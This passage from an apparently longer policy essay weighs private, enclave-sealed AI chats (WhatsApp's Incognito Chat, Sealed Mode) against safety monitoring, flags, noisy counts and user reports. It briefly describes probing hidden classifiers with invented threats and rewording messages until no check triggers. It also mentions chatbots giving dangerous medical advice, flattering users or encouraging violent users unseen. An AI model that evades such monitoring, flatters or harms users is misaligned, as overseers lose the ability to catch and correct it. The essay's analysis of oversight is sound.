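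These checks make the same errors as other automated review, such as mistaking a novel for a real plan. Sealing them in an enclave also prevents staff from learning from the checks' mistakes in real use.

Meta decides what the classifiers detect and sets the confidence score that triggers action. A user can verify only part of this. The public log has entries for the thresholds, and WhatsApp can produce a report on the user's phone with fingerprints of the safety models that were available. With these, an expert could check whether one user got the same model as everyone else. But Meta keeps the models private, so a matching fingerprint doesn't reveal what they detect. If a government persuaded Meta to refuse questions about a protest, the log might show only that Meta had installed a new model, as it would after a routine update.

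Outsiders could still test the classifiers from their own phones. They could send hundreds of invented threats, crime scenes and questions about protests, and record which ones the chatbot refused. This works because users can see a refusal, so it would not work for software that silently flagged a conversation and answered as usual.

### Releasing a flag or a count

A provider could design an enclave to release only a flag, such as "possible threat to a person", and keep the conversation sealed. To act on the flag, staff would also need to know who the user was, so the provider would have to weaken the anonymity that protects users from targeted attacks.

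Even then, staff could do little with the flag. In the earlier worked example, 540 flags came from dangerous users and 999 from harmless ones. A reviewer who could read the conversations would clear many of the 999, but one who saw only the flags could not tell a stalker from a novelist. The enclave could also release the text once its software was confident enough, much as Apple planned to unlock photos after 30 matches. That would bring back human review, and the privacy of every conversation would depend on where that threshold was set.

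The provider would set that threshold, perhaps under pressure from a government. Researchers who examined the published program could see that it was able to send out flags or text, but if the classifier remained private, they could not tell what would trigger this. Publishing the classifier would solve that problem, but it would also let dangerous users test different wordings until they found one that triggered nothing.

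Releasing only totals carries much less risk for individuals. Google already uses software in protected hardware to produce anonymous statistics, sometimes with the random noise of differential privacy. If each user can add at most one to a total, a common method gives:

published count = true count + noise, with a typical size of √2 / ε

At ε = 1, the noise added to a count is usually one or two. In the worked example, the number of flags fell from 1,539 to 1,359 when dangerous users grew quieter, and a noisy count would show that fall almost exactly. It would not show which users were in danger. The provider could not publish such counts every hour, because each new release about the same people weakens their privacy protection.

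The provider would choose what to count. Google's software for these statistics is open source, and outsiders can verify its privacy protections. A user would also want to know which questions the provider has the software answer about the conversations. The provider could add those questions to the public log, and researchers could check them against the program.

### Reports from users

With user-initiated reports, the user decides what the provider may read. Christakis and Swire compare this with ordinary WhatsApp messages, which are private unless a recipient reports them. If Meta AI told the man that it was safe to stop drinking overnight and he later learned otherwise, he could send Meta that exchange. He would choose what to send, so he could check what he was sharing.

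User reports should help Meta find answers that users recognise as wrong or offensive, but they are far less likely to reveal flattery. Someone planning an attack is also very unlikely to report himself, and the person in danger may not be in the Incognito Chat to report him, as a frightened person could in a conversation between two people.

The conversation may also be gone by the time anyone wants to report it. Help Net Security's *WhatsApp adds Incognito Chat for private Meta AI conversations* notes that the messages disappear by default and leave no record on the account. WhatsApp's transparency reports can include what the user and the model wrote, but only if the user has switched the reports on and the messages are still available. A family trying to understand a relative's death might therefore find no record of the conversation.

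### Sealed Mode

Christakis proposed Sealed Mode in March 2026 as a separate, clearly labelled place for sensitive subjects, such as "Health & Wellbeing". The provider would delete these conversations quickly and would not use them for advertising or, with narrow exceptions for safety, for training. Unlike Incognito Chat, Sealed Mode could remember earlier conversations, in a separate store that the user could inspect and erase. The man could discuss his drinking over several weeks without starting again each time.

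Sealed Mode also allows human review in exceptional cases. In the March proposal, staff could open a conversation if it met set criteria, and an unalterable record would show that they had done so. In their May paper, Christakis and Swire describe the exception as requiring the user's consent. The difference matters for safety because staff could still read about the man with the knife if the provider's criteria were enough, but would probably never see the conversation if he had to consent.

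The provider would presumably write the criteria, though Christakis leaves open who should supervise it. A company could declare that it follows the rules, an independent body could certify it, or a data protection authority could award a seal. Christakis also recommends that providers notify users when someone opens their conversation, or let them see a record of access. That would let the man check afterwards whether anyone had read his chat, but not predict what would lead someone to read it. During a police investigation, the provider might have to delay the notice to avoid warning a suspect.

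An exception for human review also weakens the technical guarantee. If the hardware lets staff read conversations under certain conditions, the user has to trust whoever controls those conditions. This may still be much better than ordinary storage if opening a conversation requires several people and always leaves a record.

### More candour with the chatbot, less for the overseer

When monitoring makes people hold back, both the chatbot and the overseer lose information. Confidential computing might lead people to tell the chatbot what they would otherwise withhold. In a conversation the provider cannot read, the man might mention that he is drinking heavily and seeking custody of a child. The model could then urge him to get medical help and make sure someone else is looking after the child. No reviewer would learn that the child might be at risk, but if he would have left this out of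 a readable chat, a reviewer would not have learned it there either.

According to eWeek's *WhatsApp’s Incognito Chat Makes Meta AI Conversations Private*, WhatsApp head Will Cathcart made the commercial case for this by saying that people wanted help with sensitive subjects but did not always want to share the information. Soldiers reported more suicidal thoughts in an anonymous survey, so it is plausible that people would also disclose more in a private chat. However, nobody seems to have published a comparison of what people write in Incognito Chat and in ordinary Meta AI chats.

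Any gain depends on users believing in a protection that is hard to understand. Participants in the Duke study by Kwesi and colleagues had trouble understanding even local processing, and confidential computing is at least as hard to explain. Incognito Chat may still reassure people because they can see its messages disappear. But messages can disappear from the screen while the server keeps a copy, as with ChatGPT's temporary chats. Users who cannot tell temporary chats from those the provider cannot read may reveal too much in the former or too little in the latter.

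The case against sealed chats is that they also protect people who mean harm. How much they weaken oversight depends on what those people would otherwise have done. In the worked example, 400 of 1,000 dangerous users still revealed their plans after learning about human review, and software caught 360 of them. If half of the 400 moved to sealed chats, the provider would lose 180 true flags. It would lose none if the other 600 moved, because they had already stopped revealing their plans. Some of those 600 might start describing their plans to the sealed model. It could refuse to help and perhaps talk them out of it, or it could fail and encourage them without anyone noticing.

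Police and child-safety groups have long made a similar argument against encrypted messaging. Meta removed optional end-to-end encryption from Instagram's direct messages five days before it announced Incognito Chat. It said few people used the feature, though some outside analysts suspected pressure from these groups. Christakis and Swire reply that police now have more evidence than ever from other sources, including location records, facial recognition and cloud backups. This is a good answer when police already have a suspect, but a weaker one when the chat would have been their first warning, as OpenAI's referral in Florida seems to have been.

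The tradeoff therefore depends on the subject. OpenAI did not refer people to the police for threatening only themselves, so sealing conversations about depression or drinking would prevent few referrals. Software inside the enclave could still show those users a helpline. The provider would mainly lose the chance to notice the model treating them badly, and noisy counts and voluntary reports would only partly make up for that. When a user threatens someone else, sealing the conversation could also prevent a warning to the victim. A provider could reduce that risk by having the enclave end a sealed chat that turned to violence and offer to continue in an ordinary one. The mother with unwanted thoughts about her baby might then lose a conversation she needed, though nobody would have read it. The man with the knife would know not to continue in the ordinary chat.
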